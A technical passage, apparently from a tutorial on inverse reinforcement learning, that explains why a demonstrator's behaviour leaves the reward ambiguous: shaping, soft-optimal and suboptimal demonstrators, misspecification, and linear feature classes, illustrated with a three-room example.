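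2. Build the inequalities. Compute the visit matrix once, then take the difference of rows for each state and alternative action. Set aside any action with the same transitions as the demonstrated one, since the two always tie under a state-only reward.

3. Test whether any reward makes the policy strictly best. Restrict every reward to between 0 and 1, then find the largest number t for which some reward satisfies F_ai · R ≥ t for all the remaining inequalities. This is a linear programme, the problem of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. If t is positive, the policy is strictly best under some reward. If t is zero, every explanation involves a tie.

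4. Find the range of each reward difference. For each pair of states, maximise and minimise r(s) − r(s′) under the same constraints, without t. If every range is just zero, only constant rewards remain.

For "always go to A", the largest t is 1, reached with rewards of 1, 0 and 0 for A, B and C. The difference r(A) − r(B) ranges from 0 to 1, so it is never negative, but r(B) − r(C) ranges from −1 to 1 and can have either sign. For the policy that stays in A and B and goes from C to A, the largest t is zero, r(A) and r(B) must be equal, and r(A) − r(C) ranges from 0 to 1. For "stay where you are", the largest t and all the ranges are zero.

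The limits of 0 and 1 only set the units, so an upper end of 1 doesn't mean that the data put an upper bound on the difference. The ranges are a readable summary of the list of inequalities, but they don't describe the whole cone because each one compares only two states. With the wall in place, r(B) − r(C) ranges from −0.9 to 1, which suggests the inequality for C but doesn't show that it involves all three rewards. Computing every range for 400 states takes 159,600 linear programmes, so in a large environment it makes sense to check only the pairs of interest.

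### When the estimated transitions are slightly wrong

When a policy implies ties, a small estimation error can wrongly exclude rewards that explain it. The earlier demonstrator, who stays in A, stays in B and goes from C to A, requires r(A) = r(B) ≥ r(C). Suppose the observer wrongly believes that an attempt to stay in A ends in C one time in a hundred. Staying in A then requires 0.99V(A) + 0.01V(C) ≥ V(B), and staying in B requires V(B) ≥ V(A). Together these imply V(C) ≥ V(A). But going from C to A requires V(A) ≥ V(C), so all three values must be equal, and the computed solution set shrinks to the constant rewards.

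A different error of the same size has the opposite effect. If the observer believes that a move from B to A ends in C one time in a hundred, then under that belief the agent may have a reason to stay in B even though A is slightly better. Rewards of 1 for A, 0.9995 for B and 0 for C appear to make the policy strictly best, although no reward does so in the real environment. In both cases the linear programme runs normally, with no sign of the error.

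Komanduru and Honorio provide a test that catches the second error. If each coefficient of F_ai is wrong by at most ε, then F_ai · R is wrong by at most ε times the sum of the absolute rewards. A strict explanation is safe if its smallest margin exceeds this amount. The rewards 1, 0.9995 and 0 have a smallest margin of 0.005 and add up to about 2, so they pass only if ε is below 0.0025, but the error in the example is 0.01. For "always go to A", the rewards 1, 0 and 0 have a margin of 1 and a sum of 1, so they pass for any ε below 1.

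Errors in the transitions can grow when they enter the coefficients, because each visit count depends on a long chain of moves. Komanduru and Honorio prove that the errors grow by a factor of at most 2((d − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)², where d is the largest number of states that can follow any one state and action. Their smallest experiments had five states and γ = 0.1, so the factor was at most 3.5, even if d was 5. With γ = 0.9 the limit would be 920, so success in those experiments doesn't imply that similar amounts of data would suffice when γ is high.

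They also give an upper bound on the number of samples needed to guarantee a correct answer from their own algorithm, which picks one reward by a support vector method. The bound is proportional to 1/β², where β is the smallest margin of the best reward whose absolute values add up to 1. As a problem approaches a tie, β goes to zero and the bound goes to infinity. The bound can also be very pessimistic. For "always go to A", with β = 1, a one-third chance of reaching each room and 95 per cent confidence, the bound is about 12.6 million samples. Because the moves never fail, observing each of the nine moves once would give the exact transitions.

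### States the demonstrator never visits

In the derivation, we assumed that we know what the demonstrator does in every state. A demonstrator who starts in A and stays there never reveals its choices in B or C. We can't write inequalities for those choices, and even the inequality for A is incomplete, because the value of going to B depends on what the demonstrator would do there.

A natural solution is to accept a reward if the logged actions are optimal together with some choice of actions in the unvisited states. In the original three rooms, this accepts only rewards that make A at least as good as B and C, since staying in A is optimal only then. With the wall between A and C, it also accepts rewards that make C better than A, but not by enough to justify the walk. Let r(A) = 1 and r(B) = 0 again. From the next step on, staying in A is worth 10, while going to B and then remaining in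 C is worth 9r(C). The agent therefore stays in A as long as r(C) is at most 10/9, or about 1.11. If the log had also shown the agent walking from C to A, the limit would have been 0.9.

A more cautious observer might accept only rewards that fit every action the demonstrator could take in the unvisited states. Every action there must then be optimal, which is too strict to be useful. In the original rooms, all three moves from B would have to be equally good, which leaves only constant rewards. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) proves a similar result for tasks with a fixed number of steps, where the rewards that pass this test have a trivial form if the data miss at least one state at every step. The paper concludes that the usual feasible set, which assumes the expert's action is known in every state, is not an interesting target for learning from such data.

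### Several suboptimal demonstrators

All the inequalities so far assume a demonstrator that makes no mistakes. Kim and colleagues instead allow demonstrator k's return to be up to ε_k below the best achievable return, where the observer specifies ε_k. They write the demonstrator's return as r · d_k, where the occupancy d_k is the list of its discounted visit counts, rescaled to add up to 1. The limit ε_k is meaningless until the units of reward are fixed, so they require the rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1 over all state-action pairs.

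The best achievable return is a maximum over all policies, but linear programming can express it without listing them. We add an unknown number v(s) for each state and require

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every action a

The optimal value satisfies this, and any v that satisfies it is at least as large as the optimal value in every state. A reward is therefore compatible with demonstrator k if, for some such v, 1 − γ times the average of v over the starting states exceeds r · d_k by at most ε_k. The solution set consists of the rewards compatible with every demonstrator. Each inequality uses only the time a demonstrator spends on each pair, so it doesn't require guessing what the demonstrator would do in states they never reach.

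Suboptimal demonstrators can add information that an optimal one can't. Suppose one agent is exactly optimal and always goes to A, so r(A) ≥ r(B). A second agent starts in B and always stays there, and we know that its discounted total is at most 0.9 below the best possible. Moving to A would gain it 9(r(A) − r(B)), so r(A) exceeds r(B) by at most 0.1. The optimal agent's behavior alone puts no upper limit on this difference. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) finds that adding suboptimal experts to an optimal one can shrink the feasible set significantly. Kim and colleagues consider the harder case in which no optimal demonstrator is available.

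An additional demonstrator can never enlarge an intersection. Kim and colleagues prove that it strictly shrinks the set if

ε′ < α / |Z|

where ε′ is the newcomer's declared shortfall, Z is the set of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and α is the share of time that the newcomer spends outside Z. We can see why from a reward that is spread evenly over Z and is zero elsewhere. All earlier demonstrators are optimal under this reward, so the old set contains it. The newcomer falls short by α/|Z|, which is more than its limit allows, so the new set excludes it.

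The main result is that if some mixture of the demonstrators is close to optimal, the truly optimal policy has only a small shortfall under every reward that remains. The shortfall can also be small when no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided the demonstrators together cover enough of the environment. This requires that, for every reward under which the optimal policy would perform badly, some demonstrator is near its declared limit and moving towards that reward would break the limit.

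Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, some of which are shortcuts an agent has to know about. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the recovered reward, averaged over 20 random maps. In the coverage test, each demonstrator knew the correct action at only one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043 for the intersection method. It barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, for a maximum-entropy method, which fits a single soft-optimal model to all the data. In another test, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. The shortfall then fell from 0.428 to 0.002 for the intersection method and from 0.594 to 0.330 for maximum entropy.

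They also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on arithmetic tasks with five tools, where each demonstrator could use only one tool correctly. The learned score ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one in 63.7 per cent of cases with one demonstrator and 75.2 per cent with five. Maximum entropy averaged 32.3 per cent, worse than the 50 per cent that a constant reward would achieve. Both experiments use demonstrators whose skills complement each other, the situation the coverage theorem describes. Demonstrators who all make the same mistake would be a harder test.

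The method also requires the declared limits to be correct. If a limit is too small, the inequalities can exclude the real reward, and the computation may not reveal the mistake, because a constant reward satisfies any set of limits and so the solution set is never empty. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them gradually while checking performance on separate data.

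## Reward changes that behaviour cannot reveal

Ng and Russell's inequalities apply to rewards that depend only on the state. If the reward can also depend on the action, the three rooms have nine rewards, one for each pair of current room and next room. In this larger space, the rewards can change by much more than a constant shift without changing the agent's behaviour.

### Potential shaping

Choose any function v that gives each state a number, its potential. Potential shaping adds the potential of the current state to the reward and subtracts the discounted potential that the agent can expect in the next state:

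r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′), summing over s′

Along a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, these additions are worth, on average,

[v(s₀) − γv(s₁)] + γ[v(s₁) − γv(s₂)] + γ²[v(s₂) − γv(s₃)] + …

After t steps, the potentials between the first and the last cancel, because each appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, multiplied by the same power of γ. This leaves v(s₀) − γᵗv(sₜ), and the second term shrinks to zero as t grows. Every policy that starts in s₀ gains v(s₀), so the ranking of policies stays the same. The Q-values of all actions in a state s rise by the same amount, v(s). A soft-optimal agent's action frequencies depend only on differences between Q-values, so they don't change either.

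Suppose room A has a potential of 10 and the other rooms have none. Staying in A then adds 10 − 9 = 1 to the reward, leaving A adds 10, and entering A from another room subtracts 9. An agent that stays in A forever gains 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An agent that leaves and never returns gains 10 immediately. An agent that leaves, returns on the next step and then stays gains 10 − 8.1 + 8.1 = 10.

Each state has its own potential, and different potential functions always produce different changes in reward. If two produced the same change, their difference d would satisfy d(s) = γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) d(s′) for every state and action. The largest absolute value of d would then be at most γ times itself, so it would be zero. Shaping therefore provides exactly one free direction per state, or three in the three rooms. One of the three is the constant shift, since a potential of 10 in every room adds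 1 to every reward.

Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999, for rewards that may also depend on the next state. Skalse and Abate use the opposite sign from the one used here, so their potential is −v. The 1999 version uses the potential of the state the agent actually reaches, so it preserves optimal policies in every environment. The version here averages the potential over the possible next states, so it depends on one environment's transition probabilities and may change behaviour in another.

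Rewards that depend on the next state also allow a second change that behaviour cannot reveal, which Skalse and Abate call S′-redistribution. If an action leads to B or C with equal probability, a reward of 1 for landing in B has the same expected value as a reward of 1 for landing in C, so the agent's choices would be the same under either. The three rooms would have 27 rewards of this kind, 18 of them for transitions that never happen, because moves always succeed. State-action rewards avoid this ambiguity because they specify only the average reward for taking an action in a state.

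### What an exactly optimal demonstrator leaves open

For an exactly optimal demonstrator, shaping accounts for only part of the solution set. Take any reward that fits the policy, and let v be its optimal value function. By the Bellman equation, the demonstrated action satisfies r(s, a) = v(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′). Any other action may fall short of this by some amount. Every solution therefore has the form

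r(s, a) = v(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) − penalty(s, a)

where the penalty is zero for actions the demonstrator takes and zero or more for all others. The converse holds too: any potentials and any such penalties give a solution, because v then satisfies the Bellman equation. The penalty for an action is what the agent would lose by taking it once and then acting optimally.

Both earlier explanations of "always go to A" fit this pattern. The state-only rewards of 1, 0 and 0 in rooms A, B and C correspond to potentials of 10, 9 and 9, with a penalty of 0.9 on every move to B or C. The reward of 1 for each demonstrated action corresponds to a potential of 10 in every room, with a penalty of 1 on every other move.

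The observer can't determine the three potentials or the six penalties, two for each room. The solution set therefore has 3 + 6 = 9 dimensions, as many as the whole space of rewards. It is only a cone within that space, because the penalties can't be negative. With n states, k actions and a deterministic policy, the solution set has n + n(k − 1) = nk dimensions. If the demonstrator sometimes takes a second action in some state, the penalty for that action must be zero, and the set loses one dimension.

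In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) derive a slightly larger set from a more general theorem. They require the policy to be optimal only from the demonstrator's starting states, so the reward may penalise every action in a state that the policy never visits.

### What a soft-optimal demonstrator leaves open

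A soft-optimal demonstrator reveals the size of the penalties. The denominator of the softmax rule equals exp(V(s)/σ), where V is the optimal value with the entropy bonuses included. Taking logarithms gives σ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Replacing Q with r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) and rearranging shows that every reward that fits the policy has the form

r(s, a) = σ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

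with v = V. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that v can be any function of the state at all. The reward σ log π(a | s), which explains the policy with every state worth zero, is the case v = 0. Shaping it adds v(s) to the value of each state and leaves the policy unchanged, so the observed policy is compatible with every possible value function.

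The formulas for the two demonstrators differ in one term. Each is a shaping term minus a quantity that is never negative, since log π(a | s) is at most zero. A soft-optimal agent's action frequencies determine the size of that quantity, but an exactly optimal agent's behaviour does not reveal it for the actions the agent avoids. The noisy demonstrator chooses A 3.5 times as often as B, so with σ = 1, moving to B is worse than moving to A by log 3.5, or about 1.25.

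There are nine unknown rewards, and each of the three rooms supplies two independent probabilities, because its three probabilities sum to 1. These provide six equations, so the solution set has three dimensions, which correspond to the three potentials. The set is flat but doesn't pass through the origin, so doubling a solution doesn't give another one. Knowing σ therefore fixes the scale of the reward. If σ is unknown, the noisy demonstrator's solution set gains a fourth dimension.

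With a finite log, the precision of the reward estimates from these equations depends on how often the agent takes its worse actions. In 100 visits to a room, the noisy demonstrator would choose C about 10 times, give or take 3, so the errors in log π and the reward would both be about 0.3. The reward is harder to estimate when the agent is nearly optimal. If σ were 0.1, the agent would take an action 0.9 worse than the best one about once for every 8,100 times it took the best. If the log never contained that action, the estimate would be minus infinity.

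### Two rewards for the noisy demonstrator

With σ = 1 and a potential of zero everywhere, the noisy demonstrator's rewards are the logarithms of its probabilities: −0.36 for choosing A, −1.61 for B and −2.30 for C. The current room makes no difference. If room A instead has a potential of 10, the rewards become:

| Current room | Reward for choosing A | Reward for choosing B | Reward for choosing C |
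|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.64 | 8.39 | 7.70 |
| B | −9.36 | −1.61 | −2.30 |
| C | −9.36 | −1.61 | −2.30 |

The agent stays in A 70 per cent of the time, exactly as under the first reward, even though staying earns 0.64 and moving to B earns 8.39. Someone who reads only the first row would wrongly conclude that the agent wants to leave A. A has a value of 10 and B has a value of 0, so the Q-value of staying is 0.64 + 9 = 9.64 and the Q-value of moving to B is 8.39. The difference is 1.25, the same as before.

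Other potentials make the reward depend only on the current room. Up to a constant, the only such reward is 2.16 for A, 0.77 for B and 0 for C, so someone who knows that the reward is state-only has only the constant left to determine. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of features can similarly rule out changes that leave behaviour the same. Without a restriction, we can't distinguish the three accounts with any amount of data from this environment.

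### Fitting a reward to a complete policy

The numerical experiment with ten states and five actions shows what happens when an ordinary fitting procedure meets this ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch drew a reward and transition probabilities at random and computed the soft-optimal policy for a discount factor of 0.95. They then searched for a reward r and a value function v that minimised the squared differences between the true probabilities π(a | s) and

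exp( r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) − v(s) )

The search ran for 2,000 steps from each of six random starting points, drawn from the same distribution as the true reward.

The fitting error fell quickly to almost zero, and the policy derived from the learned reward differed from the true policy only on a scale of ten-thousandths, but the learned reward was wrong. The paper charts the reward errors without stating their size in the text. It does report that adding a policy for a second discount factor made them about ten times smaller, leaving differences on a scale of tenths, which suggests errors of around 1 in the rewards learned from a single policy.

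The search adjusts 50 rewards and 10 values to match only 50 probabilities, so a ten-dimensional set of answers fits perfectly. Which answer it finds depends on its starting point and the details of the algorithm. A small fitting error is therefore evidence that the reward reproduces the policy, but almost no evidence that it is the true reward.

### A fixed deadline

The telescoping argument works only if the last term, γᵗv(sₜ), disappears. If the run always ends after a fixed number of steps, the term remains and its size depends on where the agent finishes, so shaping can change behaviour.

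Suppose the noisy demonstrator may make only two moves, with no reward afterwards. The frequencies of its last moves depend only on immediate rewards, so they determine the differences between those rewards in each room. The frequencies of its first moves also depend on how valuable each room will be with one move left. Comparing the two sets of frequencies separates the immediate rewards from the future ones and determines all nine rewards up to a constant.

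Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove a general version of this, extending a result by Kim, Shiragur and colleagues. Their result requires that the reward is the same at every step, that the observer knows any reward for the final state, and that the agent's options are varied enough. The observer also needs many short runs instead of one long one, because the policy changes as the deadline approaches. If the reward may vary over time, the value function can again be chosen freely.

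### Other bonuses and active constraints

The flat, three-dimensional solution set depends on the entropy bonus. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study agents that maximise reward minus some other convex function of their behaviour, called a regulariser, and agents that must also respect limits on certain costs. With a different regulariser, an agent may never take some actions, and then the unknown penalties return. A cost limit enlarges the solution set when it is active, meaning the agent is exactly at the limit.

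The paper illustrates both effects with one state and two actions that have rewards of 0 and 2. With an entropy weight of 1, the agent takes the second action 88 per cent of the time, and the logarithm of the odds gives the correct difference of 2. If a safety rule limits the second action to 75 per cent, the agent takes it exactly 75 per cent of the time. It would do the same without the rule if the rewards differed by only log 3, or 1.10. Any larger difference leads to the same behaviour under the rule, because the rule stops the agent from choosing the second action more often. Similarly, if a driver always travels at exactly the speed limit, we can't tell how much faster they would like to go.

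An observer who doesn't know about the rule would infer a reward difference of 1.10, which reproduces the behaviour while the rule is in force. If someone lifted the rule, the agent would move to 88 per cent, but the observer would still predict 75 per cent.

The other example has no rule, and the agent's regulariser is half the sum of its squared action probabilities. With rewards of 0 and 2, the agent always takes the second action, as it would whenever the second reward was higher by at least 1. The entropy bonus prevents this because its slope becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero, so the agent does best by giving every action some probability. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that any regulariser with this property limits the ambiguity to shaping, provided no constraint is active.

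Even when the squared regulariser leaves both actions in use, it changes the reward difference that a given frequency implies. An agent with this regulariser takes the second action 75 per cent of the time when the rewards differ by 0.5. The same frequency implies a difference of 1.10 under another model, and at least 1.10 under the model with a safety rule.

### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

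An observer who assumes the wrong entropy weight still learns a reward that ranks all policies correctly in the same environment, because the learned reward is a positive multiple of the true reward plus a shaping term. For example, assuming σ = 2 for the noisy demonstrator doubles the rewards for choosing A, B and C to −0.71, −3.22 and −4.61. The error matters only to someone who needs the reward's units, for example to compare it with a cost in money.

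Skalse and Abate prove that this is the only error in the soft-optimal model that always preserves the ranking of policies. For any other kind of demonstrator, there is at least one true reward for which the learned ranking is wrong. Suppose the demonstrator always tries to go to A but slips 30 per cent of the time, and it slips into B twice as often as C because B's door is nearer. Its frequencies are again 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the soft-optimal model implies that it prefers B to C, when it may well prefer C.

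An observer who assumes exact optimality believes that the demonstrator takes every optimal action and no others, and so treats the data as a list of the best actions in each state. Any departure from this assumption that changes the list also changes the optimal policies that the observer infers.

The Boltzmann-rational model is safer for an observer who only wants an optimal policy for the same environment. In this model, the agent applies the softmax rule to the Q-values of an exactly optimal agent, which don't include future entropy bonuses. Skalse and Abate show that an observer using it will infer the right optimal policies from any demonstrator that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. Soft-optimal agents don't always meet this condition, because a future entropy bonus can make an inferior action the most frequent one.

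Errors about the environment are more dangerous, because they interact with shaping. Suppose the true discount factor is 0.9 but the observer believes it is 0.89. Each of the observer's shaping terms is then v(s) − 0.89v(s′), which equals a true shaping term plus 0.01v(s′). The extra 0.01v(s′) is a real reward for entering rooms with a high potential, and the potential can be any size. If the fitting procedure gives C a potential of 1,000, the extra term adds 10 to the reward for every move to C. Under the true discount factor, the learned reward would then make "always go to C" optimal, although the demonstrator chooses C least often.

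Skalse and Abate prove that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can have the same effect. They measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank all policies identically, to 1, and no error is small enough to guarantee a distance below 0.5. The result holds for all the standard models of the demonstrator, with a trivial exception for the discount factor when actions don't affect the next state.

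These are worst cases that depend on very large potentials. If every potential in the example were between 0 and 10, the leftover would be at most 0.1, too little to overcome A's advantage of 1.25 over B. An observer with a reason to limit the size of the potentials therefore has some protection against these cases, but that reason has to come from something other than the demonstrator's behaviour.

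Small errors in the observed policy can also reverse the inferred preferences when the agent is nearly indifferent. If the true probabilities of choosing A, B and C are 0.334, 0.333 and 0.333, an error of one or two thousandths is enough to make B look like the favourite. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward has this weakness, but they add that their proof covers only rewards very close to zero, which few agents are likely to have. They also cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward and more accurate models reduced them.

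## Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of features

In the calculations so far, every state or state-action pair has had its own unknown reward. With a linear reward class, the only unknowns are the weights on a fixed list of features. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* adopted this form for very large or infinite state spaces. A car's position and speed vary continuously, for example, so nobody could store a separate reward for each combination. Abbeel and Ng add that it can be hard to write down exactly how a driver should trade off different aims. A linear class lets an algorithm learn these trade-offs from the data. The weights also assign a reward to states the demonstrator never visited, as long as the feature values there are known.

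### The cone of weights

Let Φ be a matrix with one row per state and one column per feature, so that the reward is R = Φw. Substituting this into the condition for a state-only reward gives

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^(-1) Φw ≥ 0 for every other action a

The matrix (I − γP_π)^(-1)Φ lists the discounted total of each feature that the demonstrator collects from each starting state. Each inequality requires the sum of these totals, weighted by w, to be at least as large when the demonstrator follows its policy as when it takes action a once and then returns to that policy.

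Each of these inequalities has the form c · w ≥ 0, where c is its row of coefficients. Together, the inequalities define a polyhedral cone of weights. With two features, the grid of 400 squares with five actions still has 1,600 inequalities, but only two unknowns.

In the space of all rewards, those of the form Φw make up a linear subspace, and the solutions in the linear class are the intersection of this subspace with the full cone of solutions. The intersection always contains the zero reward. If one feature is a weighted sum of the others, such as a distance given in both miles and kilometres, many weight vectors produce the same reward. To avoid this, we assume from here on that the features are linearly independent.

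When there are infinitely many states, we can't write down every inequality. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) summarise Ng and Russell's solution, which uses a sample of the inequalities and limits the size of the weights. It also penalises violations instead of forbidding them, in case no weights make the policy optimal. If we forbid violations, the sampled inequalities define a cone that contains every solution to the full set, but may also contain weights that the omitted inequalities would exclude.

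### Three possible outcomes

The demonstrator always goes to A, so the reward must satisfy r(A) ≥ r(B) and r(A) ≥ r(C). How these conditions constrain the weights depends on the features, written here as their values at (A, B, C).

| Features | Conditions on the weights | Weights that remain |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 0) | w ≥ 2w and w ≥ 0 | Only w = 0 |
| (3, 1, 0) | 3w ≥ w and 3w ≥ 0 | Every w ≥ 0 |
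| (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | w₁ ≥ w₂ and w₁ ≥ 0 | A range of directions 135 degrees wide |

With the feature (1, 2, 0), a positive weight makes B the best room and a negative weight makes C the best, so only the zero reward explains the behaviour. The class therefore contains no useful explanation, which means that either the feature is unsuitable or the demonstrator isn't optimal. Adding a constant feature (1, 1, 1) would make this harder to notice, because the computation would then return infinitely many non-zero solutions, all of them constant rewards.

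With the feature (3, 1, 0), every positive weight makes A the best room. The remaining rewards are the nonnegative multiples of (3, 1, 0), so apart from the zero reward, the answer is unique up to positive scale.

The last pair of features marks A and B, so the rewards for A, B and C are w₁, w₂ and 0. If we plot w₁ horizontally and w₂ vertically, the allowed directions run from straight down, where A ties with C, to 45 degrees above the horizontal, where A ties with B. We can turn any state-only reward for the three rooms into this form by subtracting r(C) from all three rewards. These two features therefore remove only the constant shift, and we still can't tell from the data whether B is better than C.

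An angle in weight space is a poor measure of how much the observer has learned, because it depends on the units of the features. If the second feature were (0, 10, 0), the condition w₁ ≥ w₂ would become w₁ ≥ 10w₂ and the range would shrink from 135 degrees to about 96, although exactly the same rewards would remain.

The set of weights that fit the demonstrator's behavior also depends on the environment. In the original rooms, the feature (1, 0, 0.95) allows every non-negative weight. With the wall between A and C, walking from C through B to A is optimal only if 0.9r(A) + 0.1r(B) ≥ r(C). This becomes 0.9w ≥ 0.95w, which rules out positive weights. The condition r(A) ≥ r(B) rules out negative ones, so the only solution is w = 0.

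### Why strict optimality leaves many directions

Suppose some weights w make the demonstrated policy strictly best, so that c · w is positive for every inequality. A finite MDP has finitely many inequalities, so these values have a minimum, m. Let ℓ be the length of the longest coefficient vector c. Changing the weights from w to w + u changes c · w by at most ℓ times the length of u. If u is shorter than m/ℓ, c · (w + u) is still positive for every inequality, and the policy remains strictly best.

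All weights within a distance m/ℓ of w are therefore solutions. With one feature, these weights lie on a line, and moving along it only rescales the reward. With two or more, they fill a disc or ball, which contains weights in infinitely many directions. Because the features are independent, weights in different directions give rewards that aren't multiples of one another.

For the two features that mark A and B, the coefficient vectors are (1, −1) and (1, 0). At w = (1, 0), both inequalities have a margin of 1 and the longer vector has length √2, so A stays strictly best under any change to w shorter than 1/√2, or about 0.71. For example, the weights (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) both make A strictly best, but B is better than C under the first and worse under the second.

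In a finite MDP, a linear class can therefore make the reward unique up to scale only if it has a single feature or if every solution involves a tie. Ties occur, for example, when a demonstrator stays in A, stays in B and goes from C to A. This behaviour requires r(A) = r(B) ≥ r(C), so if the two features mark A and B, the weights must satisfy w₁ = w₂ ≥ 0. The tie gives the equation w₁ = w₂, which leaves only one direction for the weights even though there are two features.

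Features that can add up to a constant need separate treatment. With the features (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), the rewards of A, B and C are w₁, w₂ and w₂, so "always go to A" requires only w₁ ≥ w₂. Half of all weight directions satisfy this, but the non-constant solutions differ only by a constant shift and a positive scale, because they all give B and C the same reward and A a higher one. We should therefore remove constants before counting features, which leaves only one feature in this example.

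Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of features never determines its scale, so the observer has to fix the scale separately, for example by requiring the weight vector w to have length 1. That requirement also excludes the zero reward.

The proof assumes an exactly optimal demonstrator. A soft-optimal demonstrator supplies equations rather than inequalities, so uniqueness depends on the rank of a matrix, as in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Even with a soft-optimal demonstrator, restricting the form of the reward may not be enough to make it unique. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* finds three free coefficients when rewards are quadratic.

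### A unique answer can be wrong

The feature (3, 0, 1) also allows every non-negative weight when the demonstrator always goes to A, so the answer is again unique up to scale. But this feature gives C a higher reward than B, whereas (3, 1, 0) did the opposite. The demonstrator's behaviour fits both rewards perfectly, so we can't use it to choose between them.

The uniqueness comes almost entirely from the choice of feature. Up to positive scale, a class with one feature contains only three rewards: the feature itself, its negative and zero. The behaviour ruled out the feature's negative. The feature already determined the ranking of B and C before the observer looked at any data.

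If only the zero reward fits, the observer can at least tell that something is wrong, whereas a unique non-zero reward can be wrong without any such sign. Adding features to reduce this risk usually widens the range of solutions again.

Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli (2017) note in *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a poor choice of features can keep an algorithm from finding good solutions, especially with linear rewards. They describe an earlier method that builds features automatically by alternating between fitting a reward to the demonstrations and adding features where the existing ones are too coarse. This helps when no reward in the class explains the behaviour, but (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) both explain it perfectly, so the method has no misfit to correct.

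### When optimality gives equations

The proof that many directions remain requires finitely many inequalities. If the demonstrator can vary its action continuously, two features can be enough to determine a unique direction, even without ties.

Suppose a driver chooses a speed v, and the reward is w₁v − w₂v², where the first term represents time saved and the second danger. We see the driver choose 30. If the only options were 20, 30 and 40, we could infer that w₁/w₂ is between 50 and 70. If the driver could choose any whole number, the ratio would be between 59 and 61. If any speed is possible, the slope of the reward, w₁ − 2w₂v, must be zero at v = 30, so the ratio is exactly 60, and even a slight change in it would make a slightly different speed optimal.

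A zero slope doesn't guarantee optimality. The weights w₁ = −60 and w₂ = −1 also satisfy the equation, but they make 30 the worst possible speed. To exclude them, we also have to check that the curvature is negative, as it must be at a maximum.

Metelli and colleagues apply this idea to whole policies. They represent the expert by a policy π_θ with k adjustable parameters θ, such as the coefficients in a formula for its action probabilities. If the expert has the best parameters in this family, then no small change in any direction can raise its expected return, so the gradient of the return must be zero:

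Σ d(s, a) ∇ log π_θ(a | s) Q(s, a) = 0, summing over s and a

Here d(s, a) is the discounted number of times the expert takes action a in state s, and ∇ means the list of derivatives with respect to the k parameters. For a fixed policy, Q is linear in the reward, so these are k linear equations in the unknown rewards.

The number of equations depends on which alternatives the observer thinks were open to the expert. Suppose the noisy demonstrator, who chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, could adjust only the probability q of choosing A and had to split the rest between B and C in a ratio of two to one. With state-only rewards, its expected reward per step after the first is

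q r(A) + (1 − q)(2r(B) + r(C))/3

If q = 0.7 is the best choice, the derivative must be zero, so r(A) = (2r(B) + r(C))/3. The rewards r(A) = 1, r(B) = 0 and r(C) = 3 satisfy this equation. Always going to C would be far better under these rewards, but that policy isn't in the family. If the demonstrator could choose all three probabilities freely, the same probabilities would be optimal only if r(A) = r(B) = r(C).

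A more flexible family of policies therefore narrows the set of rewards, as Metelli and colleagues show in general. They define the policy rank as the number of independent ways small changes in the parameters can change the policy. The rank is at most k, and also at most |S||A| − |S| because the action probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so even the most flexible family leaves at least |S| dimensions of possible Q-functions. In the three rooms, there are nine Q-values and at most six independent equations, so at least three dimensions remain. When all six equations hold and every action has positive probability, all actions in a room have the same Q-value. The remaining rewards are then the zero reward plus potential shaping.

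Their algorithm, Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning, constructs its own reward features from the expert's behaviour. It has three phases.

1. Fit a parametric policy to the demonstrations, estimate the visit counts d, and solve the gradient equations. The result is a set of basis Q-functions whose weighted sums all satisfy the equations.

2. Turn each Q-function into a reward feature by subtracting its average under the expert's policy in each state. What is left measures how much better or worse each action is than the expert's average. This subtraction is a form of potential shaping, and it doesn't require a model of the transitions.

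3. Check the curvature of the return. Discard features with mixed curvature, reverse the sign of those that curve upwards, and weight the rest so that moving away from the expert's parameters costs as much as possible in total. The weights must have length 1, which fixes the scale.

The last phase may miss the best combination, since a feature with mixed curvature could be useful together with others. Metelli and colleagues accept this because the exact optimisation is too slow for almost all real problems. The recovered reward also covers only the state-action pairs in the demonstrations. The user can assign a large penalty to other pairs, but this is a guess, since the demonstrations give no information about them.

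In a simulated taxi task with 100 expert trajectories, new agents learned faster from the reward the algorithm recovered than from the true one, whether the expert followed its policy exactly or made random choices 10 per cent of the time. In a task where a car must climb a hill, 20 trajectories from a noisy expert were enough for agents to learn faster from the recovered reward than from the original. In a control problem with a one-dimensional state, agents trained on the recovered reward approached the expert's parameter faster and more closely than those trained on the true reward. They also did better than agents whose reward was a weighted sum of either the squares or the absolute values of the state and action.

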